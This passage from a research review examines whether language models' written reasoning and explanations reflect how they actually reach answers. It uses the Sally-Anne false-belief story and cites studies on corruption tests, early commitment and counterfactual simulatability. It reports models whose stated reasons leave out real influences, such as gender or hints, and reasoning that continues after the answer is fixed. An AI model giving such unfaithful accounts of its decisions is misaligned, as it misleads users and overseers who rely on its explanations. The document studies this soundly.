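Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on its written reasoning when it can't do the task without reasoning, and they found that larger models relied on it less on most tasks. If so, we would expect a capable model's reasoning about Sally to make little difference to its answer, because the story is easy and famous. We would expect reasoning to matter more for questions about what Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks, but Lu and colleagues' small models learned to answer even those while writing almost nothing.

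Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that corruption tests have a serious flaw. Written solutions often end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and a model asked for its final answer can copy that line. Garcia gave school maths problems with correct solutions to the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Corrupting the last third of each solution, including the answer line, cut accuracy from 97% to 21%. After Garcia removed the answer lines, the same corruption cut accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

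Garcia also varied the steps and the final line separately. The table shows how often two models gave the right answer.

| Steps | Final line | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 99% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

When the final line was correct, errors in the steps hardly mattered. When the final line was wrong, correct steps helped, but both models still usually gave a wrong answer. Larger models given correct steps were much less likely to give the wrong answer from the final line. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did so 1% of the time.

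The main experiments tested how models read finished solutions that came with the problems, so they don't show that the steps are useless when a model writes its own solution. A model might need the steps to work out the final line, and then copy that line. In the television example, the final line changed because the model had continued from the mistake. The flaw matters most when researchers alter a finished text without letting the model rewrite what follows. If we changed the last sentence of the reasoning about Sally to "so she will look in the box" and the model answered "box", this would show that the model reads its last sentence, but not whether it needed the earlier ones.

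### Answers that settle early

Reasoning can also continue after the answer has stopped changing. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated when this happened in nine models on seven sets of questions. They used the logit lens, which estimates from a model's internal state which words it is likely to produce. They counted a model as committed once the right answer's estimated probability passed 30%, and checked whether the text had also reached that answer. The model's internal commitment and its text matched on only 61.9% of steps.

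Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into overlapping types, and 58.0% were "confabulated" steps, where the model kept writing but its estimated answer hardly changed. Replacing the text of these steps barely changed accuracy. Cutting the reasoning off at one of them left accuracy about 8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Most of these steps therefore seem unnecessary for the answer.

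The 61.9% figure is harder to interpret. The text counts as having reached the right answer as soon as that answer appears in it. Reasoning about Sally would usually begin by saying that she put the marble in the basket, so it would count as having reached "basket" in its first sentence, before the model had considered what she saw. Some of the mismatches may come from such early mentions, and others from errors in the estimate, although two other techniques mostly agreed with it.

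Garcia, by contrast, found that models had settled on their final answers early in fewer than 5% of cases. The two teams used different questions and measurements. Li and colleagues' results also varied widely, with a match of 91% for one model on a set of logic puzzles and 4% for another on a set of planning problems. The match ranged from 51% to 90% on the questions most like Sally's story, which are about people who keep swapping objects. But those questions ask who has an object rather than who has a false belief about it.

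Even if a model's answer, "basket", is fixed before it writes about Sally's absence, her absence might still have determined that answer. The written reason would then be correct, although writing it had no effect on the answer. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's computation before it started writing.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether the same internal concepts support a model's answer with and without written reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into many features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. With it, they identified the features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. They then removed those features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

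Removing the shared features had a large effect, whereas removing the same number of other active features had almost none. But the amount of overlap predicted the size of the effect poorly. Cases with above-average overlap had an above-average effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Wang and colleagues also found that the model didn't always write about the concepts that mattered.

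The experiment included only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and it compared the features at the moment of answering. Some of the shared features may therefore just represent the answer, such as "option B", and removing those would make the answer less likely. The results show that the model has similar internal states when it answers with and without reasoning, but not that it followed the steps it wrote.

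### Supplied reasons and mental-state questions

In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) altered the reasons given with answers to questions about beliefs, intentions and emotions. They mainly tested Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options and gives each a probability, but writes no reasoning. If they had used Sally's story, the option "basket" might have come with "she did not see Anne move the marble", and "box" with "that is where the marble is now". In the crucial version, they swapped the two reasons.

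The study used 249 questions that Jev had previously answered correctly and 1,554 that it had got wrong. The table shows Jev's accuracy when it answered the 249 questions again.

| What accompanied the options | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% |
| The same irrelevant text for each | 96.8% |
| A reason that supported each option | 99.0% |
| Reasons swapped between the right answer and a wrong one | 25.3% |

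The extra text clearly didn't make Jev fail. Badly written questions don't explain the drop either, because the drop was almost the same on the 219 questions where at least two of three human annotators agreed on the answer.

On the questions Jev had got wrong before, its accuracy was 10.0% without reasons and 71.0% when each option had its own reason. Its accuracy was 69.4% when every option had the same reason, the one supporting the right answer. The position of that reason couldn't have indicated the answer, so Jev must have used its content. The reasons may have made the questions easier than ordinary reasoning would, since GPT-6.1-Sol had the right answers when it wrote them.

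Chung and colleagues also gave eight models every combination of answer and reason to choose from. Each model chose the right reason with a wrong answer more often than the right answer with a wrong reason. The rates were 23.8% and 13.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 4.4% and 1.8% for GPT-5.6-Luna, which performed much better. Both kinds of combination appeared equally often, so random guessing wouldn't produce this difference. A model can evidently identify the standard reason for a false belief without choosing the answer it supports.

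None of the tested models wrote these reasons. The experiments show that reasons supplied by someone else can change a model's answers, but they don't show whether a reason the model writes itself produced its answer.

Another of Chung and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing that. Jev first answered a question about a character's mental state and then predicted what the character would do. Before the second question, the researchers showed it the first question again, with either its own answer or the opposite one. On BigToM, a set of stories about beliefs and actions, Jev's predictions were right 97.5% of the time after its own answer and 97.0% after the opposite one. The stated belief apparently had very little influence on these predictions. Jev might have worked out the belief again from the story or predicted the action in some other way.

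On SimpleToM, a dataset about whether characters are aware of something, giving Jev the opposite answer to the awareness question did reduce accuracy, from 88.5% to 75.5%. But the right answer to that question was always "no", and giving Jev "no" every time led to the same choices as giving it its own answers. The benefit of its own answers may therefore not have come from thinking about each character separately.

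Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, changed only how the reasoning began. They started each model's response with "Let's put ourselves in A's shoes", replacing A with the character's name, and let the model continue. Despite the title, their conversations and stories didn't involve objects being moved while someone was away.

With this opening, Llama 3 70B answered 80.5% of one set of belief questions correctly, compared with 73.6% with no set opening and 71.1% with "Let's think step-by-step". On harder questions about one character's mistaken view of another's mental state, the advantage over "step-by-step" was only about one percentage point, and the smaller Llama 3 8B did slightly worse with it.

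Leaving out the name made a much larger difference. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 62.8% to 29.4% with "Let's put ourselves in others' shoes", and to 16.2% with "Let's put ourselves in shoes of others". Guessing would be expected to score 25%. A model that had only failed to take the right person's perspective should have scored about 25% or higher, so the second wording may also have stopped it from giving a usable answer.

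Shinoda and colleagues suggest that their opening works because it makes the reasoning more faithful. When GPT-4o mini compared the reasoning from the two openings, the new opening tended to win more often where it improved accuracy more. But GPT-4o mini, like Zhong and colleagues' judges, had only the text, which doesn't show whether the reasoning produced the answer. The experiment is stronger evidence that the first few words of the reasoning can change the answer.

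More reasoning doesn't reliably help models answer theory-of-mind questions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. The reasoning models did better on one theory-of-mind benchmark, worse on another in every comparison, and worse in most comparisons on Hi-ToM, which uses stories about objects being moved.

### The explanation that users see

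Reasoning models usually write out their private thinking before they write a message to the user, such as "The basket, because she did not see Anne move the marble". Only the thinking comes early enough to have helped produce the answer.

A model's reasoning text and answer text often differ. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models general-knowledge and science questions with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and Young searched both texts from these cases for words related to the hint.

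| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the thinking only | 55.4% |
| In both texts | 32.4% |
| In the message only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The share that mentioned the hint only in the thinking ranged from 20% to 95% across the models. Some of these matches are probably accidental, because the search included common words such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", and the thinking was often thousands of words long. A model can also mention a hint without using it, and some models may have chosen the wrong answer for other reasons. Even so, someone who read only the message would often have missed a possible influence visible in the thinking.

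Deleting or corrupting a reason the model wrote after its answer can't change that answer, so this test can't show whether the reason accurately describes how the model reached it. Researchers can instead check whether the reason helps people predict how the model will answer when the story changes.

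## Whether explanations help predict a model's answers to altered questions

Suppose a model answers that Sally will look in the basket "because she did not see Anne move the marble". A reader who believes this explanation would expect the model to answer "box" if Sally had watched. If the model still answers "basket", the explanation has misled the reader. This test measures simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's answers to new questions, and it doesn't require access to the model's internal states.

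### Expectations that an explanation creates

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to use altered questions to test explanations that models write in ordinary language. They call the property they measured counterfactual simulatability. In their example, a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The broader idea of judging an explanation by whether it helps people predict a model is older.

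Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes-or-no questions and explain their answers. Language models then wrote related questions, and people worked out which answer, if any, the explanation implied. The model being tested gave the implied answer about 80% of the time. In one failure, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then said it wasn't hard to find pork belly there.

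People also rated how plausible the explanations were, but these ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the explanations predicted the model's answers. Unreliable ratings can't fully account for this, because different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. Explanations written before the answer were no more predictive overall than those written after it.

The 80% figure doesn't reveal how much the explanations helped, because readers might have predicted many of the answers without them.

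### The gain from reading an explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured what explanations add. Their test has four steps:

1. A model reads a description of, say, an employee, judges whether she will leave her job soon, and explains why.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the description, the answer and a slightly different description. It guesses how the first model would answer the new question.
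3. The predictor makes the same guess with the explanation available.
4. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether each guess was right.

They then divide the improvement by the room there was for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.30, so the predictor makes 30% fewer errors with the explanations. The same 0.06 rise from 0.50 would give a gain of 0.12. A negative gain means the predictor did worse with the explanations.

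Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Six of the seven question sets came from tables of data about patients, employees, incomes and bank customers. In these sets, the second question in each pair described another entry from the same table that differed from the first in at most two features, such as age or salary. The seventh set contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

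Explanations helped predict all 18 models' answers to altered questions, with normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. For GPT-5.2, the average accuracy of five predictors rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of 35%. The gains didn't consistently increase with model size, and the largest was for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters.

Some of the improvement came from correcting a bias in the predictors, which too often expected a changed detail to change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, the predictor Qwen3-32B expected a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% with them. Perhaps any sensible argument for the original answer would have had a similar effect, whether or not it described the model's own reasons.

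### Explanations from another model

To test this, Mayne and colleagues adapted the outsider comparison that Nisbett and Bellows had used with people. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Own explanation | Outsider's explanation |
|---|---|---|
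| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, but outsiders' explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on anything that only the model could report.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both judged that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet emphasised her low salary and junior position. In the altered question, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now expected her to stay, and Sonnet still expected her to leave. All five predictors were right about a model's new answer when they had that model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

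Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making, meaning information that an outsider lacks. But a model that generally gives a lot of weight to time in a job might cite it whenever it discusses an employee. Its explanation would then be more useful than an outsider's even if the model wrote it only by considering the case afresh. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly argues that models could predict their own answers by working out what they would say, without knowing how they work it out.

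Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of privileged access in a different test. They trained two small models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change their own responses, and also trained each model on the same data about the other. The models predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own. This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues' result, because these models gave yes-or-no predictions instead of explanations. A small advantage might also appear only in larger models.

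### A principle that failed when the genders changed

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rates they list for ten models range from 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. The definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

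In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that both options would kill four people and that staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When Mayne and colleagues put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same reversal, after justifying its first choice by a principle against taking action that harms people.

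The principles don't mention gender, so a reader would have expected both models to continue again. But each model answered each version only once, and a model choosing almost at random could also have switched. Repeating both versions would show whether gender consistently made a difference.

The moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven sets, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for the questions about diabetes. Explanations of moral choices made predictions worse for some models, including the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which had a normalised gain of −30.4%.

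### Stated influences and measured ones

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked each question more than once. In one, GPT-3.5 had to say which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and still chose the woman 70% of the time after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

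Their method gives each detail of a question two scores. The first is its measured effect. A language model rewrites the question with that detail changed or removed, and the researchers compare the answers to the two versions. If P(a) is the probability of answer a to the original question and P′(a) is its probability after the change, the size of the effect is:

effect = sum over all answers of P′(a) × log(P′(a) ÷ P(a))

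The effect is zero if the change makes no difference. If the change reduced the chance of "basket" from 90% to 10%, with "box" as the only other answer, the effect would be about 1.76, using natural logarithms. If there are several altered versions, the researchers average their effects.

The second score is the share of the model's explanations that say or imply that the detail mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores across all the details in a question. A faithful model should often cite the details with large effects and seldom cite the others.

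One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the model is asked who is generally incompetent.

| Detail | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% | 0.37 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% | 0.04 | 2% |
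| How wealthy they were | 0.64 | 0% | 0.28 | 2% |

GPT-4o nearly always answered that it couldn't tell, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous as before. Mentioning wealth apparently made the model more cautious, but its explanations left this out.

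The simple correlation for GPT-4o in this table is −0.50. Matton and colleagues instead estimate −0.34, because their statistical model also uses information from other questions. With so few details, the estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, even though it almost never mentioned wealth. A model can therefore score high while leaving out something important, so it helps to look at each detail separately.

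The three models scored between 0.56 and 0.75 on 30 questions about social bias, and between 0.30 and 0.50 on 30 medical questions. In a case about a patient who had collapsed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never cited her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answers. It always cited her vital signs, which had a much smaller effect.

Mayne and colleagues object that changing one detail at a time can produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. A model might react to the contradiction instead of the changed detail. Their method avoids this by using existing descriptions, but when two features differ at once, it is harder to tell which one the explanation got wrong.

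### Human readers and different explanations

Nearly all the predictors in these experiments were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference that could be due to chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

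Some participants predicted correctly at first, but an explanation persuaded them to change their prediction. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous.

Language models gained much more from the explanations. Accuracy rose on average by about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Some of the gain may have come from guessing more often. Without explanations, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of question, below the 50% expected from random "yes" or "no" guesses. The option to decline to predict probably lowered its score.

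The same explanation may also affect strong and weak predictors differently. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and found that the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific claims that were often wrong.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth compared several kinds of explanation. Three small models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

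| Explanation | Llama 3, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Reason written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| The most influential word in the passage | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Influential text, reworded fluently by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |

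The researchers found the influential sentences and words by altering parts of the passage and seeing how the answer changed. A plain statement of which sentence mattered was much more useful than the reason the model gave after answering. The fluent rewording added little.

Reasoning written before the answer helped most, but largely because it contained information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but also improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the next question was when that office was founded. GPT-5-mini could predict that the model would give no answer without knowing how it had reached its previous answer.

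Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations to users helped predictors more than their full reasoning did. The full reasoning was over five times as long, and most of its details may not have affected the answer. Which kind of explanation helps more seems to depend on the questions and on how much irrelevant text the predictor has to read.

### Good predictions from a wrong explanation

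An explanation can improve predictions without describing how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model answers with the marble's old location if Sally was absent during the move and its new location if she was present, but explains its answer by saying that Sally did not see the marble moved. A reader would predict "box" for a story in which Sally stays and watches, and would be right, because the model's rule also gives "box". The explanation could therefore earn a positive gain even if the model never represented what Sally saw. It could also do well on Matton and colleagues' measure, since keeping Sally in the room during the move would change the answer, and the explanation cites her not seeing the move, which usually goes with being out of the room.

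The test could expose the rule only if the altered stories included one where the rule and the explanation lead to different answers. For example, if Sally were in the room with her back turned, the reader would predict "basket", but the model would answer "box".

Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by treating an explanation as a claim about the model's behaviour, not its internal computation. Hong and Roth likewise say that an explanation can improve predictions and still be post hoc. Mayne and colleagues make the somewhat stronger claim that explanations reveal a model's criteria for deciding. Their results support this if "criteria" means the facts that affect the answer, but don't show how the model uses those facts.

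A low gain doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, either. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen arbitrarily between two equivalent outcomes. That may have been true, but it wouldn't help a predictor. Gains can also fall because a model has become easier to predict without explanations. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a Llama model to behave more consistently with rules it had stated. The accuracy of predictors who hadn't seen the rules rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less room for the rules to improve it.

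None of these experiments used stories about false beliefs. Sensible judges can disagree about whether a low salary or a short time in the job matters more, so an explanation can reveal which factor a particular model relies on. They disagree much less about where Sally will look, and a predictor that can already guess the model's answer gains little from reading its explanation.

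## Checking explanations against changes to a false-belief story

Researchers could alter Sally's story to test whether a model's stated reason, "she did not see the marble moved", reflects how it reached its answer, much as they have tested explanations of answers about employees and patients. One advantage of Sally's story is that psychologists have already identified several shortcuts that give the right answer, and the changes to the story that would show whether a model uses them.

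### Four changes that should matter

The table shows what a model would answer after four changes to the story, depending on how it makes its predictions. The "access rule" is perceptual access reasoning. Some children may reason this way, assuming that anyone who can't see the marble will look in the wrong place. The last column takes the model's sentence literally, to mean that Sally will look in the old place unless she saw the move. All the containers are closed, and Sally remembers what she sees and believes what Anne tells her.

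| What happens | Tracks her evidence | Absent, so old location | Access rule | Literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Sally watches the move through a window, then comes in | Box | Basket | Basket | Box |
| Sally is away during the move, and Anne truthfully tells her about it | Box | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Sally is away during the move, and Anne lies that the marble is in the drawer | Drawer | Basket | Basket or drawer | Basket |
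| Sally watches the move from inside the room, leaves and returns | Box | Box | Basket | Box |
| Sally and Anne become Mina and Ruth | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |

Only a model that tracks Sally's evidence gets every row right. The lie is the hardest change to get right by luck, because the marble has never been in the drawer. A model could still answer "drawer" by naming the last container mentioned, so the writer should mention the basket and the box again after the lie.

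A model's answers can fit the literal meaning of its stated reason, "she didn't see it", even when the model is bad at tracking beliefs. Suppose Anne tells Sally about the move and the model still answers "basket". That answer fits the reason, because Sally still did not see the marble moved. If the model switches to "box", its answers depend on something the reason left out. Most readers would probably excuse the omission, since people often say "she didn't see it" when they mean that she had no way of knowing. Researchers need to decide beforehand which of these meanings they are testing. The window version avoids the problem, because Sally should look in the box on either reading.

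Changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as new names, are just as necessary. Ullman (2023) discovered this by accident in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In a test where the popcorn bag labelled "chocolate" was transparent, GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what Sam was delighted to have found and loved eating. It favoured "popcorn" over "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported "chocolate", apparently because the prompt contained an extra space before one sentence. A researcher who sees an answer change after the window edit therefore needs to know how often answers also change after edits that shouldn't matter.

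### A worked result

Imagine that a model reads 100 stories like Sally's, each with its own characters, objects and containers. Every time, it names the old location and explains that the character did not see the object moved. Researchers then ask again, with these invented results:

| Change to the story | Answers that switch to the new location |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Irrelevant details, such as names | 4 |
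| The character watches through a window | 55 |

Repeating the unchanged stories changes three answers, so the model's answers are slightly random. Irrelevant edits change about as many, so there is no sign that those details matter. Letting the character watch through a window changes 51 more answers than the irrelevant edits do, give or take about ten with 100 stories. Whether the character watches therefore affects this model's answers.

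If the model always worked as its explanation implies, apart from a few random slips, it would have switched its answer about 96 times. In 45 stories, a reader who trusted the explanation would have predicted a switch that didn't happen. The totals don't show whether the model reliably handles some stories and fails on others, or whether its answers are close to random on all of them. Asking the model about each edited story ten times would distinguish these two possibilities.

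The 55 switches don't show that the model represented what the character saw. A model would also switch if it had learned to name the new location whenever a story contains a word like "watches". To rule this out, the researchers would need the stories in which Anne tells Sally the truth or a lie.

The switches also don't show that the explanation is informative about particular answers. Suppose that in another 100 stories, the model instead writes that people look for things where they left them. A reader would expect the window to matter less in those stories. But if 55 of those answers switch too, knowing which reason the model wrote doesn't help predict which answers will switch.

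The 45 failures also don't prove that the model ignored what the character saw. It may not have inferred that someone at a window can see into the room. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found a similar failure when the popcorn bag was transparent: models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is inside. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 passed stories like this once they included a sentence saying that the character could see through the container. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later work also removed many errors by stating explicitly what the altered scenes implied.

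Misunderstanding the window can't be the whole problem, at least for older models. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) told models exactly what each character had perceived, and they still did worse on false beliefs than on true ones. Adding "Sally can see exactly what Anne is doing" to the 45 stories would show how many of the failures came from that misunderstanding.

### Keeping the explanation out of later answers

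The model should answer each changed story in a new session that doesn't include its earlier answer or explanation. Otherwise it might change its answer because it had just written that the character's belief depends on what the character saw, and the explanation would have caused the behaviour it was supposed to describe.

Asking a model to explain its answer can change the answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* describes a story in which Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude, with its thinking turned off, first answered that Jake would believe the label. When asked "Why?", it changed its answer and said he would remember the toys. The scoring gave partial credit for such corrections, which is reasonable in a test of what a model can do. A test of explanations would have to count the second answer separately, because the reason given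 with it doesn't explain the first.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had models design the changes themselves. Ten models classified film reviews and pairs of sentences, tried to rewrite each text just enough to change their own answer, and then classified the new version. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. In 12 of 20 settings, the models did best when they wrote the change in the same conversation as their original answer.

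In another version of this experiment, the models were asked to give the main reason for their answer before editing the text accordingly. Their edits were closer to the passages that people had marked as important, but changed the models' answers less often. Asking for a reason apparently made the edits look more sensible to a person but less informative about the model. The same could happen with Sally, since a model asked for a reason first would naturally edit what she saw, even if its answer depended on something else.

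### Other explanations and other stories

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation contains anything that another model's doesn't by swapping in the other model's explanation, as Mayne and colleagues did. With Sally's story, both models would probably write almost the same sentence, so the swap would probably make no difference. The test would be more useful with two models that respond differently to the window. If both write that Sally did not see the move, an observer can't use that sentence to tell which model will change its answer.

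The researchers should also choose the changes and the right answers before they see any results. Ullman looked for changes that would make GPT-3.5 fail, and argues that a few failures can outweigh many successes. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right but can't multiply 213 by 261, it evidently hasn't learned a general method. This is a good argument about whether a method is general, but hand-picked failures can't be used to estimate how often an explanation misleads people.

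The choice of questions can greatly affect how much a model appears to gain from being given reasons. Chung and colleagues found that supplying a reason with each answer raised the accuracy of Jev, the model that chooses from a list, by 51.4 percentage points on a set made up mostly of questions it had previously got wrong, but by only 3.7 points on a new set.

In the same study, small changes in overall accuracy sometimes hid larger changes in individual results. When the researchers offered every combination of answer and reason for the new questions, Jev's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but about 14% of its results switched between right and wrong. Researchers who test irrelevant edits should therefore count individual answers that switch, instead of only comparing total scores.

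Developers may also train models on the changes once they are published. Ullman jokes that the paper was probably making life harder for future researchers for this reason. Ideally, researchers would finalize the stories before the test and keep them private until afterward.

### The effect of the word "thinks"

True-belief stories are the most important control, because a model that always names the old location will appear to understand false beliefs. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found that a single word can push models towards naming the old location. They tested 17 open-weight models on 192 short passages in which one character moves another's object. The owner sees the move in half the passages. Each passage ends with where the owner "thinks" the object is or where the owner "goes to get" it, and the researchers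 compared the probabilities the model gave to the old and new locations.

The word "thinks" made the models more accurate about false beliefs and less accurate about true ones. The table shows this for three sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of their main training. Since there were only two possible answers, we can convert the published accuracy scores into how often each model named the old location.

| Parameters and wording | Old location, when the owner missed the move | Old location, when the owner saw the move | Difference (points) |
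|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, "thinks" | 56% | 31% | 25 |
| 7 billion, "goes to get" | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| 13 billion, "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 |
| 13 billion, "goes to get" | 54% | 10% | 44 |
| 32 billion, "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 |
| 32 billion, "goes to get" | 83% | 25% | 58 |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model got 94% of the false-belief passages right. But it also named the old location 81% of the time when the owner had watched the move, so what the owner saw changed how often it gave that answer by only 13 points. With "goes to get", it got only 54% of the false-belief passages right, but what the owner saw made a 44-point difference. A researcher who used only false-belief stories would have preferred "thinks", even though the model's answers depended less on what the owner saw with that wording.

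Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate "thinks" with false beliefs from how people use the word. Someone who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say that Alex "knows" it, so saying that Alex "thinks" it hints that it may not be true. To test whether the word itself affected the answers, the researchers took the difference between one model's internal states for "thinks" and for "goes to get", and added it when the passage said "goes to get". The model became more accurate about false beliefs and less accurate about true ones, as it did when the passage said "thinks".

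Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models on the same passages and compared them with 613 people, who each read one passage. Whether the character saw the move detectably affected the answers of 14 models. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, and people 82.7%. The word "thinks" also made people more likely to name the old location, by about as much as it did in the average model. But whether the character saw the move affected people's answers more than those of any model.

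None of these models had to explain its answers. If they had been asked to, they probably wouldn't have written "because the question said 'thinks'", since people hardly ever give that as a reason. A test of explanations should therefore use both wordings, and should never change both the wording and what Sally sees at the same time.

### Altered stories from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

Ullman made eight changes to Kosinski's stories, four to the popcorn story and four to a story in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 failed all eight. In one version, Sam couldn't read, but the model still gave a 98% probability to Sam believing the label. In another, Mark phoned John to say he was going to move the cat, and John believed him, but the model still gave a 97% probability to John thinking the cat was in the basket.

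In Ullman's most revealing change, both men leave and come back, and the model is asked where Mark thinks the cat is. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a 99% probability, even though Mark himself had moved the cat from the basket to the box. A rule that characters who were absent during the move believe the cat is in its old location can't explain this answer, because Mark was present. The results for the cat stories fit an even cruder rule, which is to name the container the cat isn't in.

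*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reports how newer models did on rewritten versions of these stories. Full marks on each of the 14 questions required a correct answer and a good explanation. Claude scored 10 with thinking on and 7 with it off, GPT-5 scored 9.5, and DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini each scored 9. All of them handled the telephone call well, although Claude with thinking off lost half a mark. They did much worse when the returning character could see the object, either because the containers were transparent or the object was on a container instead of in it. Only GPT-5 got any marks for these stories, and only for the transparent containers.

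In one story that every model got wrong, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. According to Claude's reasoning summary, this is a "classic false belief task" and Adu will look on the chest because he doesn't know about the move. The usual reason for this prediction is true, since Adu did miss the move, but he can see the flower on the suitcase when he comes back.

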